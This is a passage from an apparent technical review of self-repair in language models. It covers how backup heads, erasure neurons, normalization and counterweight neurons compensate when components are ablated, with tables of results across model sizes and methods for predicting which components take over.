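The study did not calculate anti-erasure's overall share of the repair, because small changes in the set-up could alter the result. A few neurons often appeared to account for most of a layer's net repair, but this can mislead. The strongest few can add up to more than the layer's net repair, because other neurons make the loss worse. About 60% of the neurons in the layer hardly changed. The other 40% changed by small amounts in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

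The erasure account also fits Llama-7B, the largest of the four models, less well. In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, the neurons that repaired most had typically opposed the correct token. In Llama-7B, this was true only of the top neuron. The other strong repairers had not typically opposed the token, so their response looks more like added support.

The neurons that compensate also change from prompt to prompt. After head 10.11 in Pythia-160M was ablated, no neuron was among the ten with the strongest repair effect on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Different neurons probably erase different predictions, so a list of compensating neurons from one kind of text may be of little use for another.

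Erasure is also common in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The similarity averaged about −0.2 between neighbouring layers, while layers further apart showed no such opposition. MLP layers did most of the reversing.

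To test whether one layer was responding to another, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's output as it entered the next layer. The reversal grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the output completely, the next layer's output pointed partly in the same direction as the missing one, especially early in the network. Anti-erasure alone would only bring the opposition to zero, so this change of sign suggests that the next layer partly replaces what is missing. They caution that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that a separate repair mechanism could be responsible.

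They suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes those that do not fit, but they have not tested this directly. The pattern is also strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, whereas the erasure in the Chinchilla model occurs in late layers and concerns the logit of one token. GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern, so reversal between neighbouring layers cannot be the general cause of compensation.

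### Replacement, released opposition and rescaling

These mechanisms can restore the same amount of a logit, but only some of them move a function to another part of the model. When attention layer 20 of the Chinchilla model contributes more after layer 18 is ablated, it takes over some of the support for the answer. No function moves when an MLP neuron stops erasing, or when the negative heads in GPT-2 small suppress the right name less. Rescaling does not require any component to change its output.

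To isolate the effect of rescaling, Rushing and Nanda held every later component at its output from the intact run and let only the normalization adjust. This alone restored a significant part of the lost logit. They had first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism, but this part looks like a side effect of how normalization is computed. They suspect that other kinds of repair may also be by-products, perhaps of each layer refining the prediction built up by earlier layers.

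The distinction matters to a developer who has removed a component to remove an ability. Ignoring constants, rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it cannot change their order. If the ablation has moved the right answer out of first place, rescaling alone cannot restore it and can only make the model more confident in whichever token now ranks first. Released opposition and genuine replacement can both change the order, because they affect some tokens more than others.

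In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the indirect object task in larger models. They ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, much as the name movers do in GPT-2 small. They then divided the repair exactly into three contributions: weaker copy suppression, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and the effect of normalization.

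In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads led to a repair of 0.97 in the logit difference. Of this, 0.51 came from the other heads and MLP layers, 0.32 from weaker copy suppression, and about 0.14 from normalization. About half of the repair could therefore be replacement, but some of that half may be reduced opposition, because the 0.51 also includes any MLP neurons that erased less than before.

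### Compensation and model size

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Because the strongest heads contribute different amounts in different models, the researchers made the damage comparable by adjusting each ablation on one set of prompts until it removed a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 from the logit difference. They then measured the response on 2,000 new prompts. In the table, a positive response offsets the loss, and a negative figure in the last column means that the ablated model favoured the right name more than the intact one did. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

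| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Weaker copy suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
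| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models recovered slightly more than the whole loss, while the two largest recovered only about a third of it. Even models of similar size compensated differently. Most of the compensation came from weaker copy suppression in the 410-million-parameter model, but nearly all of it came from other heads in the 1-billion and 1.4-billion models.

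Normalization compensated for 1% to 15% of the removed contribution, well below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of metric, because rescaling changes a quantity in proportion to its size, and the logit difference between two plausible names is often much smaller than the full logit of a correct token. With a logit difference of about 4, typical of these models, a 2% rescaling adds only about 0.08.

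Larger models had less copy suppression, so they could recover less of the logit difference when an ablation weakened that suppression. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, the copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, a quarter of its size. In the intact 12-billion-parameter model, they lowered it by only 0.2, or about 5%.

The small net response of the other heads understates how much some of them compensate. Gupta and colleagues selected the heads whose changes helped most and held them at their outputs from the intact run. In the 12-billion-parameter model, this raised the remaining loss by 0.30, although the net response of all the other heads had been only 0.07. The selected group contained one head in the 1-billion-parameter model and 34 in the largest. With so many heads involved, helpful and harmful changes may cancel out, but Gupta and colleagues have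 not tested this.

When both these heads and the copy-suppression heads were held at their intact outputs, the loss in the three largest models exceeded the direct contribution that ablation had removed. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss was 1.02 and the removed contribution was 0.85. Ablating the retrieval heads must therefore have caused further damage downstream, which the responses of the other heads normally limit.

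The trend was similar when the retrieval heads were damaged but still running. Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of the heads' weights to 4 bits, simulating quantization, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. In OPT, a family of models from Meta, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

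This decline with size does not carry over directly to other tasks. When McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts, the model recovered about 70% of the loss at its middle layers. Gupta and colleagues removed selected heads from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on a name-copying task, and it recovered about a third. The Pythia comparison also has only one trained model at each size, so some of the differences between neighbouring sizes may be due to chance in a single training run.

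## Are compensating components switched on, or already opposing?

When a backup head contributes more after an ablation, it may have been dormant until the loss of the primary components activated it, as Gong and colleagues describe. Or it may have been responding to those components all along in a way that reduced its own contribution, and the ablation removed that suppression. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this response already exists in the intact model, and that this single mechanism explains self-repair.

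Researchers can measure a model's capacity to compensate before they remove anything if the compensating response is always present, but not if the removal switches it on.

An ordinary ablation cannot show whether a compensating component switches on or responds continuously to the primary signal, because it measures the component only with the primary components intact and with them removed. Both kinds of component can produce the same two measurements. Weakening the primary signal gradually should distinguish them. A component that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some threshold, while one that responds continuously should change in proportion to the loss.

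Some evidence counts against the idea that damage in general switches on the backup heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads in GPT-2 small for sets that matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal hurt the task and shifted the output. They removed each of the 16 closest matches and ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance grew. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 40% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. When they removed the name movers themselves, it did so 94% of the time.

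*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a hybrid image model. It compared ablation with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the removed block computed, and found that compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. In both cases, compensation follows the loss of a particular signal. These results fit components that switch on when that signal is lost as well as they fit components that respond to it steadily.

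### Weakening a signal by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, to judge factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. A pair might read "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The team measured the logit difference between the right and wrong verdicts at the position where the model answers. For each model, they kept only the pairs it judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs.

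They studied units smaller than a head or a layer, which they call directions. Most were single neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or combinations of neurons. Each writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by an activation that depends on the prompt. They used only the weights to select the directions that most promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, such as "true", "wrong" or "lie".

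Only a few of these directions, one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models, had a large effect on the verdict. When Ahmad and colleagues gave these primary neurons the activations they have on the partner statement, the logit difference fell by 53% to 57%. The swap inserts the wrong signal as well as removing the right one, so a component that carried the verdict alone would reverse it, which is a fall of 200%. A fall of more than 50% therefore doesn't mean that the neurons carry more than half of the verdict. The right verdict stayed ahead on average, so much of the information must reach the output by other routes.

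The swap also gave them a way to weaken the signal gradually. They set each primary neuron to various points on the line between its activations on the two statements, and described each point by a dose, λ:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value they give the neuron, and m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements. Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it has the midpoint value and no longer distinguishes true from false. At λ = −1 it has the partner's value, so its signal is inverted. They also tested doses down to −7, which exaggerate the wrong signal beyond anything in their data.

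### A nearly straight response

To measure what another direction contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues nested one intervention inside another:

1. They set the primary neurons to the chosen dose on one statement and recorded the logit difference.
2. They applied the same dose to the partner statement and recorded the activation of the direction under study.
3. They reran the original statement at that dose, but gave the direction the activation from step 2. The resulting fall in the logit difference is the direction's contribution, E.

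The damage from the dose itself affects both runs of the original statement, so it cancels out. E is a total effect. Earlier studies of self-repair mostly tracked direct effects, which can miss a component that acts through other components.

For doses between 1 and −1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the direction contributes when the primary signal is neutral. It reflects information that reaches the direction by other routes, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ (gamma) is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, which works against the primary signal. A direction with a positive γ passes the signal on, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay.

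Suppose a direction has an own value of 1.0 and a γ of −0.9. In the intact model it contributes 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, so it looks idle. It contributes 1.0 when the primary signal is neutral and 1.9 when the signal is inverted. Neither own nor γ changes across these cases, although the rise from 0.1 to 1.0, seen alone, could look like a dormant component switching on. A counterweight also need not oppose the right answer overall, because its negative response to the primary signal may only cancel support that it gets from elsewhere.

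Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line for each direction using doses of 1, 0 and −1. They then tested the lines' predictions at doses of 0.5 and −0.5, which the fits had not used. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the new measurements that the lines predicted.

| Model | Directions the primary neurons can reach | Counterweights | Relays | No reliable slope | R² on held-out doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
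| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 14 | 3 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 0.65 |
| All | 81 | 52 | 16 | 13 | |

Of the 81 directions, 68 responded to the primary signal, meaning their slopes were reliably different from zero. This test did not require a line to describe the response well, and a line fits a few of the 68 poorly. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff.

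The held-out doses also lie between doses used in the fits, so any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. Interpolating between the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The average response is therefore smooth and slightly curved, with no sign of a sudden switch. But each point averages hundreds of statements, so the average could look just as smooth if a direction switched on sharply at a different dose for each statement.

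### What the strongest counterweights do

The strongest counterweight in each model is a single neuron. The next table shows its contribution according to the fitted line, averaged over true and false statements. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Own | γ | Intact (λ = 1) | Signal neutral (λ = 0) | Signal inverted (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 | 0.017 |
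| Gemma-2-9B | −0.218 | −0.727 | −0.945 | −0.218 | 0.510 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.393 | −0.399 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.006 |

All four neurons oppose the right verdict in the intact model, which supports the claim that the opposition exists before any ablation. When the primary signal is neutral, all four still oppose the right verdict, though less strongly, so losing the signal doesn't turn them into substitutes for the primary neurons. Any of them support the right verdict only when the signal is inverted, and that support is substantial only in Gemma.

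The size of the neuron's contribution differs greatly between models. With the signal inverted, Gemma's neuron supplied 31% of the remaining logit difference on true statements, while Llama's supplied less than 2%. Qwen's neuron switched from opposing to supporting only at exaggerated intervention strengths, where the model's answer had already flipped.

### Why ablation methods show different amounts of repair

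Any value that replaces a neuron's activation corresponds to a dose, including the values used in zero, mean and resample ablation. The dose depends on where the replacement value falls relative to the neuron's activations on the two statements.

Suppose a primary neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 1. Because zero is below the midpoint, zero ablation reverses the signal on the true statement (a dose of −0.5) but only halves it on the false one (a dose of 0.5). The table applies these doses to the invented counterweight with an own value of 1.0 and a γ of −0.9.

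| Replacement for the primary neuron's activation | Dose, true statement | Counterweight's contribution | Dose, false statement | Counterweight's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Zero | −0.5 | 1.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Mean of a balanced set (1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Value from another true statement (3) | 1 | 0.10 | −1 | 1.90 |
| Value from another false statement (−1) | −1 | 1.90 | 1 | 0.10 |

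The counterweight is the same in every row, but the apparent repair on the true statement varies with the ablation method. It is 1.35 under zero ablation, 0.9 under mean ablation, and either 0 or 1.8 under resample ablation, depending on which statement supplies the replacement.

Every ablation in the table gives an average contribution of 1.0 across the two statements. A fixed replacement that lowers the dose on one member of a pair raises it on the other, and Ahmad and colleagues show that the effect of γ then cancels in the sum. The choice of ablation method therefore matters most for individual prompts and for samples dominated by one kind of prompt. In a balanced sample, a fixed replacement can remove a counterweight's response to the primary signal, but only an intervention that moves true and false statements in opposite directions, such as the swap, can reverse it.

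Mean ablation was neutral on average, but its dose varied widely between pairs, with magnitudes as high as 5.1. Doses get this large when a neuron has nearly the same activation on both statements, because the formula then divides by a very small Δ. In GPT-2 small, the dose from mean-ablating name mover 9.9 fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of prompt pairs. For name mover 9.6, it did so on 40%, although the median dose was close to zero for both heads.

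Finding only some of the primary components has a similar effect. Gemma has two primary neurons, and 12 other directions oppose the verdict in the intact model. When both neurons received a dose of −3, 10 of the 12 directions switched to supporting the verdict. When only one neuron received that dose, three switched, regardless of which neuron it was. A researcher who knew of only one primary neuron would have seen much less compensation.

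Uneven doses may also explain some of the noise in earlier work. Rushing and Nanda took the large variation between tokens as a sign that a single clear mechanism was unlikely. But a regular response will look erratic if the same ablation delivers a different dose on every prompt. No one has tested this on their data, which came from ordinary text, where a token has no matched partner from which to calculate a dose.

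### How much of the response is rescaling?

Rescaling by the final normalization could in principle have produced the changes that Ahmad and colleagues attribute to counterweights. If nothing else changed, each direction's contribution would follow a simple rule, where σ is the normalization factor in the intact model and σ′ is its value at the new dose:

E(dosed) = (σ / σ′) × E(intact)

The ratio σ/σ′ is always positive, so rescaling cannot turn opposition into support. When σ shrinks, rescaling would instead make an opposing neuron oppose more strongly. Gemma's strongest counterweight went from −1.42 to 0.47 on true statements when the primary signal was inverted, a sign change that no positive ratio can produce.

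Ahmad and colleagues measured the ratio on 50 pairs in each of three models and found values between 0.89 and 1.16. They then calculated how much of the change rescaling could explain for the strongest counterweight in each model. In half the cases, rescaling predicted a change in the wrong direction. In the rest, it explained at most 4.5% of the change, and at most 0.6% at full inversion, the strongest dose within the natural range.

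This bound applies only to swaps. A swap replaces one signal with another, so it need not shorten the residual stream vector, and at large doses the vector often grew. Deleting a component usually does shorten it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling occurs after deletions and recommend holding σ fixed in that setting. Rushing and Nanda's finding that rescaling contributes to self-repair after an ablation therefore still holds, and counterweights alone cannot explain all the effects of an ordinary ablation.

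### Neighbouring layers that reverse each other

Components also commonly oppose each other when nobody intervenes, as neighbouring layers do in five of seven model families. Patrawala and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between neighbouring layers, which is weak opposition but far from chance. When they compared neighbouring layers on different tokens, so that neither layer could be responding to the other, the similarity stayed close to zero and rarely fell below −0.1.

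The reversal occurs on nearly every token. Patrawala and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B with a similarity below −0.1. Words such as "sustainability" averaged about eight such pairs, while line breaks and parts of dates averaged 12 or more. The researchers suggest that tokens whose meaning depends on the surrounding text need more correction.

Models learn this behavior during pretraining. OLMo 7B, which has published intermediate checkpoints, showed no consistent reversal 5% of the way through training. The pattern had begun to appear by 21%, then strengthened and spread to more layers.

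Although the average is −0.2, a single layer can cancel one part of its input and amplify another. Patrawala and colleagues used a linear approximation of each layer to estimate how it responds to small changes in its input, and applied this to the strongest parts of the previous layer's output. The response to many of these parts was about −1, which cancels them completely. For others it was about 0.5, which amplifies them. Where neighbouring layers showed no reversal, most responses were close to zero.

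The reversal also grows with the strength of the previous layer's output, as expected if it counteracts that output, but it levels off or weakens when the output is amplified to an extreme. This makes it plausible that ablation often lifts opposition that was already active.

Yet the two findings cannot describe the same mechanism. Patrawala and colleagues saw reversal only between immediate neighbours, whereas the strongest counterweights of Ahmad and colleagues are three to twelve layers after the primary neurons. The reversal is also absent from Microsoft's Phi models and from GPT-2, although GPT-2 small repairs itself and has a strong counterweight in head 10.7.

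### Can one mechanism explain self-repair?

The evidence for a single mechanism comes mainly from one task and from the single position where the model gives its verdict. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law holds when a model writes longer text. They also chose directions with a readable vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes their selection, not the whole model. Components that write nothing recognisable about truth could behave differently.

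The counterweights did not depend entirely on the swap. Ahmad and colleagues also trained a disturbance that pushed the models towards the wrong verdict through many layers at once. Of the 31 directions they compared under the swap, this disturbance and the two combined, 15 became supporters in all three conditions, on both true and false statements. This suggests that the response is real and fairly robust in about half of the cases, and depends partly on the method in the others.

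The straight line also holds only over a limited range. Beyond full inversion, most responses level off, and only 10 of the 68 directions stay on their line. Mean ablation of head 9.6 often falls outside this range. An ablation outside the range still causes a response, but the line does not predict its size.

Ahmad and colleagues tested components that other researchers had chosen, using the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. On 300 pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged, they varied the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together. Ten heads in their version of the circuit sit in later layers, where the change can reach them. Seven of these followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, known for copy suppression, had a γ of −0.89, backup head 11.2 had −0.13, and the other five were between −0.02 and −0.08.

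Of the three exceptions, head 11.10 has the clearest explanation. Its response was curved, apparently because much of the name movers' signal reaches it through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10's response became almost straight. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded.

These counts depend somewhat on the analysis. With different reference values, all ten heads passed, although the predictions for held-out doses were less accurate. When the fit left out the intact model, two of the reachable heads no longer passed, and a head in layer 8 passed even though the name movers cannot change its output.

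The method also has a limitation that testing more tasks would not remove. The dose changes only what differs between the two prompts in a pair. In the indirect object task, a swap makes the name movers copy "John" instead of "Mary", but they still copy a name from the sentence. Ablating them can also remove the signal, common to both prompts, that some name was copied. A backup that responds to the absence of any copied name could therefore switch on after an ablation and still show almost no response to a swap.

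Ahmad and colleagues say their account would be wrong if a component were barely coupled to the primary signal in the intact model and became active only after an ablation. They add that none of their results rules out such a component. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 are natural candidates, because Wang and colleagues counted both among the backups but neither responded measurably to the swap in the main analysis.

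## Predicting which components take over after an ablation

If the weights stay fixed, removing a component can change the output only of components that come later in the computation. For example, ablating name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small can affect the MLP in layer 9 and everything in layers 10 and 11, but not the other heads in layer 9. Only 24 of the model's 144 heads and three of its 12 MLP layers can therefore change in response. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a change at one position can't affect earlier positions. Further training removes these limits because it can change the weights of any component.

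A component can also become more important without changing its output, because the model depends on it more once another source of the same information is gone. Ablating the name movers cannot change the output of backup heads 9.0 and 9.7, so these heads could become more important only in this way. A useful prediction therefore has to cover both components like these and those whose output will change.

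A head's depth is a reasonable first predictor of whether it will take over after an ablation. All eight known backup heads of the indirect object circuit are in layers 9 to 11, but so are 25 other heads that are neither backups nor name movers.

### Why the intact model can hide a backup

One might hope to find backups by measuring every component in the intact model. The proof by Gong and colleagues that this can fail uses a small model that works like an OR gate. A primary component P and a backup B can each supply the answer, and a third component N does nothing. The strength of the answer is:

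answer = q + (1 − q) × b

Here q is 1 when P is present and 0 when it is removed, and b is B's activation, which is 1 unless someone ablates B. While P is present, the answer is 1 for any value of b, so ablating B has no effect and the derivative of the answer with respect to b is zero. N also has an activation of 1, an ablation effect of zero and a derivative of zero, so these measurements do not distinguish B from N.

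If we remove P, the answer is still 1 because B supplies it. Ablating B as well then changes the answer to 0, while ablating N instead still has no effect.

The proof covers measurements of one component at a time, so it does not rule out predicting the backup from measurements that relate a candidate to the primary component. It also assumes that the backup has no influence in the intact model, but real backups usually have some.

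Hang Chen and colleagues describe AND and ADDER gates alongside the OR gate in a 2025 paper on circuit completeness. An AND gate needs both inputs, and an ADDER sums them. The table shows how much the output falls when B is removed, if each active input adds 1.

| Gate | Effect of removing B while A is present | Effect of removing B once A is gone | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | −1 |
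| OR | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Many methods for finding circuits disrupt one component at a time in a working model. As Ahmad and colleagues note, this kind of search misses components that feed into OR gates. Restoring one component at a time in a disrupted model reveals the inputs of an OR gate but misses those of an AND gate, because restoring one input is not enough to activate the gate. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches.

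### Measuring each candidate twice

Conditional co-ablation looks for the growth in the last column of the table. The researcher has to supply the primary heads, and the method then ranks all the others:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate head by itself and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate all the primary heads together and record the new logits.
4. With the primary heads still removed, ablate each candidate again and record the change from the logits in step 3.
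5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

The size of a change covers the whole vocabulary, so the method does not need to know which answer is right. For a change v in the logits, it is:

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the intact model gives token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift that all tokens share, which would not affect the prediction. The weighting makes likely tokens count more. Gong and colleagues average the result over prompts.

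With a single primary head, the difference between the two logit changes equals the effect of removing both heads minus the sum of their separate effects. If there are several primary heads, a candidate can interact with each of them, with each pair, and with larger groups. The same subtraction gives the total of these interactions without measuring each one separately.

The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates. GPT-2 small has 141 candidates, excluding the three name movers, and needs 283 ablated runs of the prompt set, which take about six seconds on one GPU. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and takes about six minutes.

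### Finding the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested how well co-ablation recovers the eight known backups from the 141 candidates. It scored 0.941 on the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking gives 0.5.

Attribution patching (AtP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating every component from one forward and one backward pass. Compensation can make this estimate inaccurate, because a component's direct effect and the opposing responses of later components partly cancel in the gradient. János Kramár and colleagues developed AtP* to reduce such errors. Its GradDrop correction repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's computation. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so that effects of opposite sign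 cannot cancel. Joakim Edin and colleagues developed GIM, which instead changes the gradient calculation itself to account for interactions between components.

These corrections give a better estimate of how much a masked component matters, but they do not identify the components that masked it. The table uses the paper's seed-by-seed results, in which AtP* scored 0.665 on the intact model. The paper's headline comparison gives 0.815 for the same method.

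| Score | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the ablation effect | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| AtP | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's importance before and after the ablation. Gradient scores used this way do nearly as well as real ablations. Measuring importance only after the ablation is less effective, because heads that were already important still rank high.

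The ranking is good but mixes the known backups with other heads. Four of the eight known backups are in the top eight places, and about six are in the top 20. Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them put all eight in the top 20, with a ROC-AUC of 0.984. Gong and colleagues kept the subtraction because division is unstable for heads with almost no effect in the intact model.

The result depends strongly on which heads are chosen as primary. The ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40 with random sets matched to the name movers, to 0.36 with the induction heads and to 0.69 with the S-inhibition heads.

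Knowing only some of the primary heads did little harm, as removing just one name mover still gave a score of 0.94. Including unrelated heads did more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A researcher who is unsure whether a head is primary may therefore do better to leave it out.

Rescaling does not explain the result: with every normalization factor fixed at its intact value, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983.

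### Could the test be circular?

Wang and colleagues found the eight backups by ablating the name movers, which favors any prediction method that also ablates them. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second answer key using only the intact model. They selected heads that attend to the correct name and copy what they attend to. The three with the largest direct contributions to the model's answer were the three name movers. Five others with small contributions made up the new key, and three of these were known backups.

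Co-ablation identified the five heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for the effect of ablating each head in the intact model. The five heads also contributed more to the repair than control heads matched for layer and importance.

In this circuit, a head that does the same job as the name movers but contributes little is a good candidate to take over. To spot such heads, researchers need to understand in detail what the primary heads do, and they rarely have that understanding.

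A simpler method also did well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.93. It ranks heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers in the intact model. Much of this success may reflect depth, because heads in later layers tend to score higher. Among only the heads in layers 9 to 11, the method's ROC-AUC fell to 0.776, while co-ablation still reached 0.909.

### Do the selected heads carry the repair?

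Recovering known labels does not prove that the selected heads protect the answer. Gong and colleagues had frozen the known backups at their intact outputs to show that those heads protect it, and they ran the same test on the top eight heads from several rankings.

| Heads frozen after the name movers are removed | Fall in the logit difference | Known backups among them (average) |
|---|---|---|
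| The eight known backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top eight by co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by effect after removal only | 0.03 | 1 |
| Top eight by shared activity with the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top eight by AtP* | 1.36 | 0 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The heads selected by co-ablation contribute more to the repair than the known backup heads do, although only half of them are known backups themselves. This supports the suspicion that the list of known backups is incomplete. But AtP* selected none of the known backups, and freezing the heads it selected did even more damage.

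Negative heads may explain part of this. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by the change in their direct contribution, and the top eight repeatedly included the copy-suppression head 10.7. Freezing the top eight lowered the logit difference by 1.62. Head 10.7 suppresses less after the ablation, but freezing it keeps its suppression at full strength, so the test counts that reduction in suppression as repair.

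Another test removed the selected heads along with the name movers and compared the outcome with removing the known backups. The logit difference was off by an average of 0.99 with the co-ablation heads, 1.24 with random heads and 2.70 with the AtP* heads. Co-ablation therefore reproduced the loss of the known backups only modestly better than chance.

The order is different for accuracy, which was 71% without the known backups, 78% without the co-ablation heads and only 18% without the AtP* heads. But removing the AtP* heads also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about three times as much as removing the co-ablation heads did. The best choice depends on whether the aim is to identify the backups or to disable the behavior.

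### Other circuits and larger models

Only the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small has a list of known backups. To test other circuits, Gong and colleagues removed a group of primary heads and ranked the remaining heads by how much performance fell when they froze each one at its output from the intact model. They compared this ranking with the one from co-ablation using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

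| Primary heads removed | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.066 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.030 |
| Average | 0.123 |

The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests (three per group), so the method provides some information about other mechanisms. But the average correlation of 0.123 is far too low to predict how much a given head will compensate.

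Even for the name movers, the rank correlation is low despite the ROC-AUC of 0.941. ROC-AUC depends only on whether eight backups rank above the rest, while the rank correlation also depends on the order of more than a hundred other heads, most of which probably do little. Heads before the name movers cannot respond to their removal, so freezing these earlier heads has no effect. Their co-ablation scores can still vary because their importance may change, which weakens the correlation further.

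Gong and colleagues also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads chosen by one of several methods. Averaged across model families, the damage was 6.7 times as large when co-ablation chose the ten heads as when they were chosen at random.

Qwen2.5-7B, where the ratio was 22.5, raised this average considerably. Without that model the average was 3.55, and the smallest ratio was 1.9. AtP* did about as well overall, with an average of 6.86, although it used only the intact model. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, ablating each head alone gave a ratio of 8.8, compared with 4.6 for co-ablation.

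A plausible reason is that induction heads usually work in parallel, as in the small transformers of Singh and colleagues. Ordinary importance scores can identify heads that already contribute in the intact model, so comparing two states adds less.

### Predicting the response from the weights

Co-ablation requires running the same ablation whose effects a researcher may want to predict. Ahmad and colleagues tested whether they could predict the size of γ, the slope of a direction's response to the primary signal, from the weights alone.

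If a later neuron reads the residual stream along nearly the same line as the primary neuron writes, the primary signal should affect it strongly. The researchers measured this alignment with the absolute cosine similarity:

alignment = |v·w| / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Here w is the vector the primary neuron writes, and v is a vector the later direction reads through. They took the highest value when the direction had several such vectors. They compared this value with those for 2,000 random readers in the same layer, because what counts as high alignment may differ between layers.

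| Model | Later directions tested | Rank correlation between alignment and the size of γ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 0.73 |

The correlations are strong for a calculation that never runs the model on a prompt, but they apply only to components downstream of the primary neurons. Of 16 directions that come before or beside the primary neurons, two were among the best aligned in the study, but their measured coupling was about 70 and 170 times weaker than their alignment would suggest.

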